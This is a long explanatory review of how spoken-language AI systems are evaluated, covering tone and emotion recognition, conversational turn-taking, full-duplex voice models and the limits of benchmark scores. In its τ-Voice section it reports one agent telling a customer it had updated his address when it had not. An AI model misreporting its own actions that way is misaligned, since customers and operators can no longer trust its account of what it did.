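| Conflicting | 39.0 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 37.4 | 39.1 |
| No words | 32.6 | 15.7 | – | 21.0 | – |

Chen and colleagues conclude that these models transcribe more than they listen. The results on neutral sentences partly support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% when given only the transcripts, but this isn't evidence of skill because "neutral" was the right answer to every question. When given the audio, it scored about twice as high as it would have by always choosing the most common label, so it did get some information from the voice, but it chose "neutral" far too often.

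Another open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, provides clearer evidence of a bias towards words. Its accuracy on the neutral sentences fell from 34.0% with audio alone to 19.8% when Chen and colleagues added the transcript. The transcript only repeated words already in the recording, but adding it made the model rely less on tone of voice.

When the cues conflicted, every model given only the audio did worse than it would have by always choosing the most common label. The models tended to answer "ridicule" or "frustration" regardless of the emotion behind the sarcasm. They seem to have detected the conflict but been unable to interpret it. The clips averaged 3.5 seconds and came without the surrounding conversation, which in real life often reveals that a remark is sarcastic.

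Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) controlled the conflict between words and voice more tightly in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*. They wrote 104 sentences with a language model and used three speech generators to produce each one in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices, which made 1,248 clips. They told four open models to ignore the words and name the emotion in the voice.

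When the sentence named an emotion, as in "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!", the models' answers matched the voice in 25–29% of clips and the words in 80–100%. A model that went entirely by the words would match the voice 25% of the time, because the voice and the words agreed in one clip out of four. Audio Flamingo 3 went entirely by the words on the clips from one generator.

Some of the synthetic voices were unconvincing. Human listeners identified the intended emotion in 39–62% of the synthetic clips, depending on the generator, and in 71% of real recordings. But a classifier that used only the sound got about half of the synthetic clips right, so the clips contained information that the four models did not use.

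Peng and colleagues tried to make the tone of their synthetic clips clear. In one example, someone who has to congratulate a person he dislikes says "Happy birthday to you, this is a gift for you" in a perfunctory voice. Twelve experts discarded clips with weak or ambiguous tone, leaving 378 in Chinese and English. The test therefore excludes the ambiguous remarks that real callers make. Peng and colleagues report that leading emotion recognisers still did much worse on these clips than on ordinary ones. Their own system, which processes the words and the sound separately before combining them, outperformed the others.

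Stress can change the meaning of a sentence without expressing any emotion. If the customer says "I don't want the *new* plan", he may be happy to keep the old one. If he says "*I* don't want the new plan", someone else might want it. Researchers could test whether a model understands this by recording the same sentence with different words stressed and asking a question whose answer depends on the stress. None of the three benchmarks of spoken replies described below does this. SpeechParaling-Bench includes stress, but only tests whether a model can produce it on request.

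### Benchmarks of spoken replies

Yang and colleagues' *ParaS2SBench* tests whether a model changes its reply when the user's voice changes. Each of its 1,200 synthetic prompts comes in two versions with the same words. For example, a user says, either happily or angrily, that the city is planning a new mall near his house. A good reply shares his excitement if he sounds happy and asks about his concerns if he sounds angry. The prompts cover emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. The benchmark also includes 1,490 real recordings of emotional speech.

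An automatic judge scores each reply from 1 to 5. A model that ignores tone often gets 5 for one version and 1 for the other, so an average near 3 suggests that the model isn't adapting to tone. A cascade that passed only the transcript to its language model averaged 3.18. Among seven existing end-to-end models, Gemini scored highest at 3.55, followed by GPT-4o Audio at 3.40. On sarcasm, GPT-4o Audio scored 2.96, slightly below the cascade's 3.01.

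Yang and colleagues also gave a language model the transcript with a correct label for the user's tone, and had speech software read its replies aloud. This system scored 4.73, so choosing a suitable reply is fairly easy once a system has been told the tone. The test can't show whether the other models failed to detect the tone or detected it and ignored it.

The end-to-end models may be worse at handling emotion than their scores suggest. Human experts gave replies from three of them average emotion scores of 2.4–2.7, about a point below the judge's. The benchmark also rewards models for acting on guesses about a user's gender. In one of its examples, a good answer about gym clothes recommends sports bras to a female voice and tank tops to a male one, which some users would find presumptuous.

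WavBench has 17,577 items, of which 9,915 concern sound. These sound items cover ten attributes, including emotion, pitch, speed, volume, accent and background noise. Li and colleagues tested five models: GPT-4o Audio, Qwen3-Omni, Kimi-Audio, MiMo-Audio and Step-Audio-2-mini. When asked to identify an attribute, the models were right 75–93% of the time on emotion, 44–55% on speed, 31–51% on volume and 23–34% on pitch. Speed, volume and pitch had three options each, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

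Models identify emotions surprisingly well given that they can barely tell a high voice from a low one. They may have learned emotion labels directly from examples, without learning to describe the features that carry the emotion. The clips may also be easy. Li and colleagues discarded clips that an emotion classifier scored low for the intended emotion, which would tend to remove subtle ones. Qwen3-Omni scored 93% on WavBench's emotion questions but only 29% on the neutral sentences in LISTEN. A company that advertises high accuracy on emotion should therefore say what kind of recordings it used.

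The models did worse when they had to respond to tone without being asked. In single exchanges, their delivery scored 2.5–3.5 out of 10. In four-turn conversations, delivery fell to 1.0–1.3, while the score for what they said rose from 1.1–2.4 to 4.4–4.9. On a long call, a system might follow the subject well but not adjust its manner as the customer grew impatient.

The third benchmark, *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), mainly tests how models produce tone. It has 1,001 queries in parallel English and Chinese versions, covering more than 100 features such as a hesitant tone, a whisper or a yawn. The queries fall into three tasks. In the first, the model repeats a sentence in a specified style. In the second, it changes its delivery partway through, for example from happy to sad. In the third, called situational adaptation, it must infer the user's tone and reply suitably.

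Gemini 3 Pro, acting as the judge model, compared each reply with one from a fixed baseline model and awarded a point for a win and half a point for a tie. The scores out of 100 were:

| Model | All tasks, Chinese | All tasks, English | Situational adaptation, Chinese | Situational adaptation, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Realtime Voice | 70.8 | 31.4 | 58.2 | 46.1 |
| GPT Audio | 39.1 | 49.4 | 40.2 | 57.7 |
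| Gemini Audio | 28.2 | 65.0 | 23.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 22.6 | 13.7 | 44.6 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Realtime | 14.3 | 15.5 | 49.3 | 48.6 |

These scores compare each model with a baseline, which was Gemini Audio in English and Doubao in Chinese, so a model's scores in the two languages aren't directly comparable. GPT Audio's 57.7 in English means that it did somewhat better than Gemini Audio, not that 57.7% of its replies were suitable. The judge ranked the models almost exactly as human raters did, but with only five models, this is weak evidence that its individual decisions were right.

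Changing delivery partway through a sentence was the hardest task. Gemini Audio failed 67 of 190 items on situational adaptation in Chinese, and Liu and colleagues attributed 43.3% of these failures to neglecting the user's tone. In one, a user said sarcastically, "Look at what you've done, truly 'perfect' isn't it?" and Gemini Audio answered that it was glad the user thought it was good. In their summary, Liu and colleagues present the 43.3% as a finding about voice models in general, but it comes from one model in one language.

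None of the three benchmarks tested the newest commercial systems, such as GPT-Live-1 or Gemini 3.8 Live. These systems may well do better, but their scores on spoken reasoning questions can't show whether they do, because the answers to those questions don't depend on tone.

### Whether a voice reveals what someone feels

Every emotion test needs a right answer for each recording. This is usually the emotion an actor meant to portray or, in natural conversation, the emotion annotators heard, and neither is a measurement of what the speaker felt.

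Critics of emotion recognition object that people vary in how they express a feeling, and that those who sound alike may not feel the same. A call-centre worker may sound cheerful because the job requires it, and the customer on the renewal call may sound resigned because he has a cold.

Listeners' mistakes lend some support to this objection. In Corrêa and colleagues' study, listeners chose from only four emotions and still misjudged 29% of the real recordings, in which speakers were expressing emotions on purpose. People who aren't trying to show their feelings are presumably harder to read.

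Culture and language may make tone even harder to read. Corrêa and colleagues cite an experiment in which voice and words influenced listeners' judgements to different degrees in different languages. The recordings researchers use also come from few people. One dataset in LISTEN has four male speakers from a single British university, and another has two actresses. A system trained on them learns how those people perform anger, but a customer from another country may express it differently.

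This evidence shows that listeners disagree and that the data are narrow, but not how often listeners misjudge a speaker's real feelings from their voice. To measure that, researchers would have to compare listeners' judgements with independent evidence of the feelings, such as the speakers' own reports, which can also be wrong.

The main reply to the objection is that a system only has to predict how listeners would perceive the voice, not know what the speaker feels. Researchers can check its predictions against listeners' ratings. This works only if the listeners agree reasonably well with one another. They should also resemble the people who will use the system, since a tone that sounds curt in one country may be normal in another.

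The reply applies to uses that depend only on how a voice sounds. A system can ask a doubtful-sounding customer to confirm his choice, pass an angry-sounding caller to a person, or check that its own synthetic speech sounds friendly. If it misjudges the customer's tone, the usual result is an unnecessary question. But the reply does not protect against misuse, because a sales-driven agent also only has to detect which customers *sound* resigned.

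Agreement among listeners doesn't justify uses that depend on what a person actually feels or thinks, such as scoring a job applicant's enthusiasm or deciding whether someone making an insurance claim is lying, because all the listeners could be wrong. Nor does it justify inferring a speaker's health, identity or politics. Some laws also restrict emotion recognition even when it is accurate.

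## How a system times its speech in live conversation

When the customer on the renewal call goes quiet before saying "Fine", the agent has to judge whether he has finished, is still thinking or is waiting for a reply. People make such judgements constantly, and much faster than most voice systems do.

### How people take turns

Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, used video recordings of natural conversations to time how quickly people answered yes/no questions in ten languages. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that the average gap was 208 milliseconds, with language averages from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. Speakers of all ten languages tried to avoid both long gaps and talking at the same time.

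Later studies found averages close to the lower end of this range or outside it. *Human turn-taking development* cites a comparison of 24 languages that found an average gap of 59 milliseconds. In Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language, 62 question-and-answer pairs had an average gap of 750 milliseconds, although *Expanded transition spaces* urges caution in comparing this figure with the ten-language study. The usual figure of 200 milliseconds is therefore a rough guide to human timing, and some communities are comfortable with much longer silences.

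A listener who waited for the speaker to finish before planning an answer could not respond in 200 milliseconds. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* estimates that finding a word and preparing to say it takes 600 milliseconds or more, and that preparing a whole sentence takes well over a second. Listeners must therefore predict how a turn will end and start planning their reply while the other person is still talking.

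Delay can also carry meaning. Stivers and colleagues found that people confirmed something faster than they denied it, so the customer's long pause before "Fine" hints at reluctance. For the same reason, an agent that takes two seconds to answer "Can I keep my old price?" may sound as if it is about to say no.

Conversation also depends on sounds that don't fit neatly into turns. A listener uses a backchannel, a short acknowledgement such as "mm-hmm", to show attention without trying to take the turn. Someone who interrupts is trying to take it, and the other speaker usually has to stop. Repair fixes a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding, as when the customer says "the fifteenth, no, the sixteenth" or asks "Sorry, which plan?" An agent can't always tell from the first word which of these it is hearing. If the customer says "yeah" while the agent is describing a plan, he may want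 it to continue, or he may be starting to say "Yeah, I've heard all this".

### The cost of waiting for silence

A simple cascade waits until the caller has been silent for a set time, then starts preparing its answer. The delays below are illustrative, but they show how the time adds up after the customer's last word:

| Stage | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| The sound travels to the company's server | 50 |
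| The system waits to check that he has finished | 500 |
| The speech recogniser completes the transcript | 150 |
| The language model produces its first phrase | 400 |
| The speech generator produces its first sound | 150 |
| The sound travels back to the customer | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,300** |

The total is more than six times the average gap that Stivers and colleagues found. Faster computers would help only up to a point, because the 500-millisecond wait alone is more than twice the human gap. Shortening the wait to 200 milliseconds would cut the total to 1,000 milliseconds, but the agent would interrupt more callers who had only paused to think. Developers can save time by running stages in parallel, for example by having the language model start on an unfinished transcript and discard its work if the caller continues.

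Models that process audio directly removed some of these stages. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it said the model could respond to speech in 232 milliseconds at best and 320 on average, which is close to human timing. But ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, released that summer, still treated silence as its cue to speak. It often mistook a brief pause for the end of a question and interrupted, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*.

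More reasoning has since made some systems slower. In May 2026, GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 seconds to produce audio at its minimal reasoning setting and 2.33 seconds at its high one, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. At the minimal setting, the model led Artificial Analysis's test of conversational timing with 96.1%, but it does much worse on Big Bench Audio than at the high setting.

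### Listening and speaking at once

A full-duplex system handles incoming and outgoing sound as two parallel streams. It repeatedly decides whether to speak, wait, acknowledge or stop.

Moshi, published by the research laboratory Kyutai in 2024, is a well-documented early design. According to gentic.news, software first divides the sound into 80-millisecond frames and represents each frame with several tokens. One token mainly captures what someone is saying, and the others capture how it sounds. A network with 7 billion parameters follows the conversation from frame to frame, and a smaller network works out the tokens within each frame.

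For every frame, Moshi predicts a piece of text, its own next sound and the user's next sound. While listening, it predicts silence for its own stream, and it starts speaking when it predicts speech instead. The model can therefore learn timing from recorded conversations along with the words. Predicting the user's stream may also help it anticipate the end of the user's turn, as a human listener does.

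Moshi had only one voice and one role, which made it less useful to companies. *PersonaPlex* (2026) describes a full-duplex model from NVIDIA that takes a written description of a role and a sample of a voice to copy. The broadband provider could describe a renewals agent in a paragraph and supply a recording of the voice it wanted. The developers trained the model to follow such prompts using a large set of synthetic conversations, which they created with language models and speech generators. The software that generates such conversations partly determines their timing, so a model trained on them could learn to take turns more neatly than real callers do.

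### How GPT-Live-1 divides the work

OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 in ChatGPT in July 2026 and offered it to other companies through its API in September. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the voice model decides many times per second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It passes questions that need a web search or longer reasoning to a second model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch.

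Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe how OpenAI keeps the second model from holding up the conversation:

1. When a call starts, a server opens a session with the second model and loads the conversation so far, before anyone has asked a hard question.
2. When the voice model passes on a question, the request travels separately from the audio. A slow search can delay its own result, but it can't stop the sound.
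3. The voice model keeps talking and listening while the second model works.
4. When the result arrives, the voice model brings it into the conversation.

Suppose the customer asks whether leaving his contract early would cost more than renewing it. The voice model can say it is checking and answer a question about broadband speeds while the second model does the calculation. This design can fill the long silences that Lin and colleagues' earlier two-model system left before its answers. But Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that there is a limit to how long a delay conversation can hide, and a customer may notice that the agent is stalling.

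The rest of ChatGPT still needs a record of separate messages, so a server has to reconstruct turns from overlapping speech. As more sound arrives, the server may revise the newest message's words, timing and even speaker. A brief "okay" from the assistant while the user is talking may not be recorded as a separate message. If the renewal agent's record were made this way, the company would have to check how overlaps were recorded before using it as proof that a customer had agreed to a price.

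OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1 against Advanced Voice Mode. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports these figures from OpenAI, in percent correct, with GPT-Live-1 at its high reasoning setting:

| Test | Task | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Expert-level science questions | 45.3 | 84.2 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure information on the web | 0.7 | 75.2 |
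| τ³-Voice Telecom, OpenAI's version | Spoken telephone-company support | About 30 | About 65 |

These scores measure the voice model and GPT-5.5 together, because GPT-Live-1 could pass the difficult part of a question to GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's best text models. Advanced Voice Mode did its own reasoning. In the support test, GPT-Live-1 solved about 37% of the tasks when its second model was the faster GPT-5.5 Instant, 7 points more than Advanced Voice Mode. Most of the improvement to 65% therefore seems to have come from using a second model that reasoned for longer. The tasks also took longer, roughly 385 seconds instead of 225.

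OpenAI's comparison of whole conversations is better evidence about timing. People talked to both systems for 5–10 minutes and preferred GPT-Live-1 in 75.7% of cases. Better answers from GPT-5.5 may have influenced that preference, but people also rated turn-taking and interruptions. All these results are for the July model, and LLM Reference's *GPT-Live Models by OpenAI* lists a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, from October.

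### Dessa

The payments company Block announced a full-duplex model called Dessa on 23 October 2026. Block says it trained Dessa from scratch on recordings of human conversation, without any text or existing models. Moshi, by contrast, predicts text alongside its speech, and GPT-Live-1 relies on a text model for difficult questions. Block also says Dessa can run on a high-end MacBook Pro and can laugh or say "yeah" while the other person is still talking.

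In one of Block's recordings, Dessa completes a person's sentence when she can't remember a film title. In another, described in NDTV Profit's *Jack Dorsey's Block Unveils Dessa AI Model That Laughs*, it mistakes its partner for someone called Ronaldo. The News International's *Block’s Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* reports a third in which Dessa keeps guessing after a person tells it that it has won a guessing game. A model can evidently react at the right moment without having followed the conversation.

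Every demonstration so far comes from Block. The Indian Express' *Jack Dorsey’s Block unveils new voice AI model* notes that the company has published no evaluation, model weights or API, so outsiders can't yet measure how often Dessa interrupts or misunderstands people. Block says a small group of AI safety researchers will get early access.

### Tests of timing

Full-Duplex-Bench is a widely used series of tests. Version 1.0 plays recorded or synthetic speech to a model and calculates how often it takes the turn:

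turn-over rate = samples in which the model takes the turn / all samples

A model should take the turn when the user finishes or interrupts, so a high takeover rate is good in those cases. A low rate is good when the user merely pauses, since the model should stay quiet, and when a backchannel would be enough. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) reports 353 samples for pauses, 55 for backchannels, 119 for ends of turns and 200 for interruptions.

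Testers have to read these rates together. A model that starts talking at every silence would get a perfect score for ends of turns, but it would also interrupt everyone who paused. *D2* (2026), which converts the turn-based model Qwen3-Omni into a full-duplex one, shows how this trade-off works. Its developers varied how much sound the model processed at a time and reported these results:

| Model | Replies when the user finishes | Average delay | Stays quiet during synthetic pauses |
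|---|---|---|---|
| D2, 80 ms at a time | 99.2% | 0.52 s | 21.3% |
| D2, 160 ms | 100% | 0.54 s | 19.0% |
| D2, 320 ms | 100% | 0.71 s | 25.5% |
| D2, 640 ms | 99.2% | 1.01 s | 55.1% |
| BayLing-Duplex | 85.7% | 5.57 s | 72.2% |

The fastest version of D2 replied in about half a second but spoke during almost four out of five pauses. The slowest version waited through more than half of them but took another half-second to reply. BayLing-Duplex, another full-duplex model, was better at waiting but took more than five seconds to reply. A customer thinking over his options would probably prefer the slowest version of D2, while one asking quick questions might not.

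In version 1.5 of Full-Duplex-Bench, while the model is speaking, the user interrupts or says "mm-hmm", someone else talks to the user, or there is speech in the background. Version 2 runs longer conversations, with GPT-Realtime playing the user. *Instruct-FD* (2026) objects that using GPT-Realtime makes the results harder to reproduce and limits the test to what GPT-Realtime can do.

Scores from different tests are hard to compare because, as *TurnBench* (2026) points out, each full-duplex benchmark defines backchannels and interruptions in its own way. Lu and colleagues also found that papers citing "FD-Bench" may refer to either of two unrelated series. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) found that systems behaved differently in English and Japanese, so good timing in one language doesn't guarantee good timing in another.

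### Tests of whole tasks

A voice agent can time every reply well and still get the task wrong, for example by renewing the wrong contract, so *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested timing and task completion in the same calls. The voice systems handled 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, such as exchanging an order or changing a plan. A task counted as a success only if the company's database ended in the right state and the agent had told the customer what they needed to know.

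GPT-4.1 played the customer, with a voice from a speech generator. Every two seconds while the agent was talking, a language model read the conversation and decided whether the customer should interrupt. An interrupting customer could keep talking over the agent for up to five seconds, and the agent passed if it stopped within two seconds. Similar checks determined when the customer gave backchannels. The customer also coughed and said things like "hold on" to someone else, which the agent was supposed to ignore.

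In clean calls, the customer had an American accent and never interrupted. Realistic calls added other accents, noise and a poor line, as well as the interruptions and distractions. The timing scores come from the realistic calls:

| Measure | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, clean calls | 31% | 49% | 51% |
| Tasks completed, realistic calls | 26% | 35% | 38% |
| Average time to reply or stop talking | 1.14 s | 0.90 s | 1.15 s |
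| Replied or stopped when it should | 69% | 100% | 83% |
| Interrupted the customer, per turn | 21% | 14% | 84% |
| Ignored sounds that needed no reaction | 54% | 6% | 57% |

OpenAI's system responded whenever it should have, but it also reacted to almost every cough, "mm-hmm" and remark to someone else. Its perfect score for responding is therefore weak evidence that it could detect when a response was needed. It also had the lowest interruption rate in these results, although Ray and colleagues say elsewhere that Google's system had the lowest.

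Some moments were awkward in ways the average doesn't show. In one call, the agent asked which of two problems to deal with first, and the customer said "Jigsaw first" before it had finished. The agent correctly stopped talking but then said nothing for five seconds. Later the customer told someone else to give him a moment, and the agent replied "Sure, take your time," as if he had been speaking to it.

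When the same tasks were given in writing, GPT-5 completed 85% of them and the non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 completed 54%. The best voice system nearly matched GPT-4.1 in clean calls, so much of its gap with GPT-5 probably came from weaker reasoning. Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed calls and found that the agent, rather than the simulated customer, made the first serious mistake in most of them. Many agents couldn't get past the identity check because they misheard names and email addresses, even when the customer spelled them out. One agent told a customer it had updated his address when it hadn't.

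The simulated customers had perfect memories and more patience than real customers, so the systems could do worse on real calls. But the systems date from December 2025 to February 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

OpenAI says that GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra as its second model, ranks first on Tau3, a later version of these customer-service tests. It also reports a gain of 30 percentage points over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. Both are OpenAI's own results, and a buyer can't tell from the 30-point gain alone whether the model got better at waiting through pauses or at handling interruptions. In the same announcement, the language-tutoring company Speak reports that in its early tests, GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems.

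OpenAI's other tests include 97 spoken banking tasks and a set of requests in which people hesitate or correct themselves. For those requests, one test checks whether the system uses the right tools in the right order, and another checks whether its spoken answer fits what the person meant. A renewal agent needs both abilities, since it could change the contract correctly and then tell the customer the wrong price.

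Most of these tests measure success on a single attempt. *DuplexWorld* (2026) also measures how often a system succeeds on all of several attempts at the same task. If an agent had a 65% chance of completing a renewal and each attempt was independent, it would succeed three times in a row only 27% of the time. In practice, attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so testers have to measure the rate of repeated success directly.

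Almost all the tests also assume a single customer. *μ-Bench* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks treat any second voice as a distraction, even though several people may share a call and want different things. If the customer's wife joined the renewal call and said, "No, keep the old plan", an agent that had learned to ignore other voices might renew the contract anyway.

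## What speech benchmark scores do and do not show

Suppose two suppliers offer the broadband provider an agent for its renewal line, one advertising 70% on a speech benchmark and the other 75%. The higher-scoring agent may still be the worse choice, because a system can earn points on many of these tests without using the sound of anyone's voice, and a five-point difference can be due to chance.

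### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | What a high score establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about a clip | The system can pick the right answer from a short list | Whether it needed the sound, and whether it would act on the answer during a call |
| Open spoken answers graded by a judge model | The judge model rates the answers highly | Whether human listeners would agree |
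| Simulated callers with a task to complete | The system can complete that task with that caller | How it copes with real callers |
| Human preference votes | Listeners like the system better than the alternative | Why they like it, and whether its answers were right |

Multiple-choice tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but answers can be marked wrongly. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026), Foo, Yang and colleagues checked 185 answers whose format made them hard to mark. A text-matching program marked 26.0% of them the same way as human markers, while a language model did so for 97.2%. High scores on such tests also show little about how well a system converses. *Human or Machine?* (2026) compared voice systems' reasoning accuracy on one multiple-choice benchmark with how often people took them for human. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship.

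Simulated callers come closer to real use, and τ-Voice checks the company's database, which requires no subjective judgment of quality. But Mangla (2026) points out in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* that the correct action in τ-Voice does not depend on how the caller sounds. A system that ignored tone could in principle get full marks.

Preference votes can capture qualities that scoring rules leave out, but they can't separate timing from content, as in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Live-1 with its older voice mode. They also don't show whether listeners would mistake a synthetic voice for a person's. *The State Of TTS* (2025) proposes measuring how often they do. It found that in many existing tests even the real recordings scored poorly on this measure because the speakers sounded monotonous.

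### The transcript-only baseline

A test might ask questions about a recorded call, with four possible answers to each. Guessing would score 25% on average. If a system scores 70% when given the audio and 62% when given only the written words, the words and the answer options account for 37 of the 45 points above guessing. Only the other 8 points are evidence that the system used anything in the audio beyond the words.

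Those 8 points are a net figure. The sound may have helped on 12% of the questions and misled the system on 4%. The system may also have misheard some words that were correct in the transcript, which would hide part of its gain from tone.

The comparison works best when the same language model handles both versions. In one of Billa's tests, on emotion in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 51.9% with the audio and a cascade scored 51.8%, so hearing the actors gave Gemini no visible advantage. On sarcasm, Gemini scored 68.1% and the cascade 60.0%. That gap is also about 8 points, but the cascade used a different language model, so Gemini may have been better at spotting sarcasm in the words.

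A simpler control removes the transcript as well and leaves only the question and its options. Foo and colleagues did this with eight models on three widely used benchmarks. The average scores, in percent correct, were:

| Benchmark | With audio | Question only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 25.0 |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 25.0 |
| MMAU-Pro, multiple choice | 50.0 | 36.0 | 25.9 |

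Some questions in audio benchmarks can be answered without hearing the audio, such as one about the source of a "moo sound". Foo and colleagues conclude that models keep 60–72% of their scores without any audio, but that figure includes points they would get by guessing. If those points are subtracted from the scores with and without audio, the models keep 45% on MMAU, 29% on MMAR and 42% on MMAU-Pro, which is still high for tests of hearing.

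The question-only control removes both words and tone, so it can't separate the two. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) therefore uses three text-only baselines: the question alone, the question with a transcript, and the question with a detailed written description of the audio. Developers of other tests have begun to publish at least one such figure. In the Spanish benchmark *ESCUCHA* (2026), a text-only model scored 41.0%, compared with about 23% for guessing, and the developers suggest treating the text-only score as the floor for audio systems.

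Mangla applied the most demanding version of the control to agents' actions, using 183 scenarios from 14 sectors. In one, a customer calmly agrees to have his electricity cut off on Friday. In another version of the same call, a medical monitor beeps behind him, and the right action changes from booking the disconnection to putting a hold on it. Mangla measured how much each system gained from the sound like this:

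gain = (system's score with audio − its score with the transcript) − (the same difference for a cascade)

The second part allows for the effects of transcription, such as a dropped word. Of the 23 systems that could take both audio and text, 11 had a gain reliably above zero, including only one of the seven commercial real-time agents in that group. The median score of all 28 systems on the calls with an audible cue was 0.34 out of 1, the same as the cascade's. Three systems scored higher than the cascade without a reliable gain from the sound, so a reader who ranked systems by accuracy alone would have concluded that these three were using it.

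The systems that did use the sound did so almost only when their instructions stated the rule, for example that a certain background noise requires a certain action. This finding is useful to a company writing instructions for its agent.

The exact figures call for caution because the study is a preprint by one independent researcher and most of the speech is synthetic. A judge model approved 247 of the 309 scored clips without any person rating them, and its judgments had matched people's on only a third of the clips used to check it. Some systems may have failed because the cue was hard to hear, although people who rated clips chose the intended cue 78% of the time.

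*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, run with human raters for Hume AI, a company that sells voice technology. Each of 15 voice systems received either audio or a transcript. Ten systems did worse with audio than with a transcript on nine natural-sounding scenarios, and ten did better with audio on ten scripted scenarios. Nine systems did better with audio on one set and worse on the other, which suggests that a comparison with so few scenarios can't show whether a particular system uses information in the audio beyond the words.

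### Synthetic test speech

Recording people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a speech generator read existing written tests aloud. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes converting text questions to audio, playing them to the model and scoring only the words of its replies, except where the sound itself was being tested, as in tests for voice cloning.

OpenAI listed the weaknesses of this approach. Equations and code are awkward to read aloud, and the speech generator may cause a wrong answer. The synthetic questions may not represent real use, which includes varied intonation, background noise and other people speaking at the same time. Scoring only the words also misses faults in the model's audio, such as stray noises or a sudden change of voice.

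Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, made sets of synthetic copies of 507 recorded Turkish sentences and ran the copies and the originals through up to 19 speech recognisers. For each set, they calculated how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate a recogniser's true error rate equally well. A set in one generator's standard voices was equivalent to about 9 real recordings. The best set, which cloned each speaker's voice and added the noise and sound quality of the original recording, was equivalent to 122 with six recognisers and 70 with all 19.

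The synthetic sets mostly ranked the recognisers correctly, even when the error rates were wrong. One generator's clones best reproduced which sentences were difficult, but the average error rate on them was 10.2 points too low, so they were only as useful as 3 real recordings. A buyer could reasonably use such a test to choose between two recognisers, but could still badly misjudge how many mistakes the chosen one would make.

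Synthetic speech may be good enough for testing models on plain questions in a clear voice. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) gave two models 100 maths problems in a synthetic voice and in three human voices. One model scored 95% on the synthetic version and an average of 95.7% on the human ones, and the other scored 47% and 49%.

Everyday speech is harder to imitate. *VoxMind* (2026) tested a voice agent on 150 requests. When people spoke the requests, the agent's scores on two measures of tool use fell from 93.3% to 86.0% and from 67.3% to 60.7%. But 60 of the human recordings included deliberate stutters, hesitation or noise, so the drop can't be attributed to human voices alone.

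Tone is even harder to synthesize. In *MultiVox* (2025), expert listeners rated on a five-point scale how well a voice conveyed the intended cue, such as an emotion. Professional actors averaged 4.6, and two speech generators averaged 3.1 and 2.4. Generators have improved since, but a test of emotion that uses synthetic speech should still report whether people could hear the emotion in it.

### How well judge models agree with listeners

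Judge models make it affordable to grade thousands of spoken answers. To check one, researchers often compare its ranking with human listeners' ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

n is the number of items ranked, and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If listeners rank four voices A, B, C, D and the judge model ranks them B, A, C, D, the correlation is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

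Ayllon and colleagues compared seven judge models with human raters on synthetic speech. For expressive delivery, the average correlation between their ratings was 0.47. It fell to 0.25 when they left out cases where the words or an explicit instruction made the intended emotion obvious. These correlations mean that a judge and the listeners would agree on the better of two voices roughly 66% and 58% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was also weaker for acoustic quality, which includes naturalness, than for questions with a definite answer, such as whether the voice read a number correctly.

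In *ParaPairAudioBench*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) studied how judge models go wrong. They played pairs of clips to five models and asked which clip better fitted a description, such as which speaker was whispering, with "tie" as a third option. People were right 79.2% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 61.5% of the time.

The models rarely recognised a tie. When judging which clip stressed a given word, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in 82.3% of cases with a winner but only 19.3% of ties. It judged speaking style correctly 83.8% of the time when both clips had the same words but 36.6% of the time when the words differed, while people did about equally well in both cases. Some models favoured whichever clip came first or second. Liu and colleagues tried to cancel this bias in their benchmark by randomising the order. Jeon and colleagues tested models from 2025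 or earlier, and newer ones may be better judges.

Most of the difficulty seems to be in hearing the tone. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found that judge models agreed with people much more closely when the models read transcripts with notes such as "[laughs]" than when they listened to the audio. The problem remains, because a person or another model has to write the notes.

### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that testers could have asked. For a score p on n separate items, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

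margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% on 500 items has a margin of error of about 4 points (66% to 74%). If the two suppliers' agents scored 70% and 75% on different sets of 500 items, the margin for the difference between them would be about 5.5 points, so the 5-point lead could be due to chance. Giving both agents the same items usually allows a more precise comparison, because testers can count the items on which only one agent succeeded.

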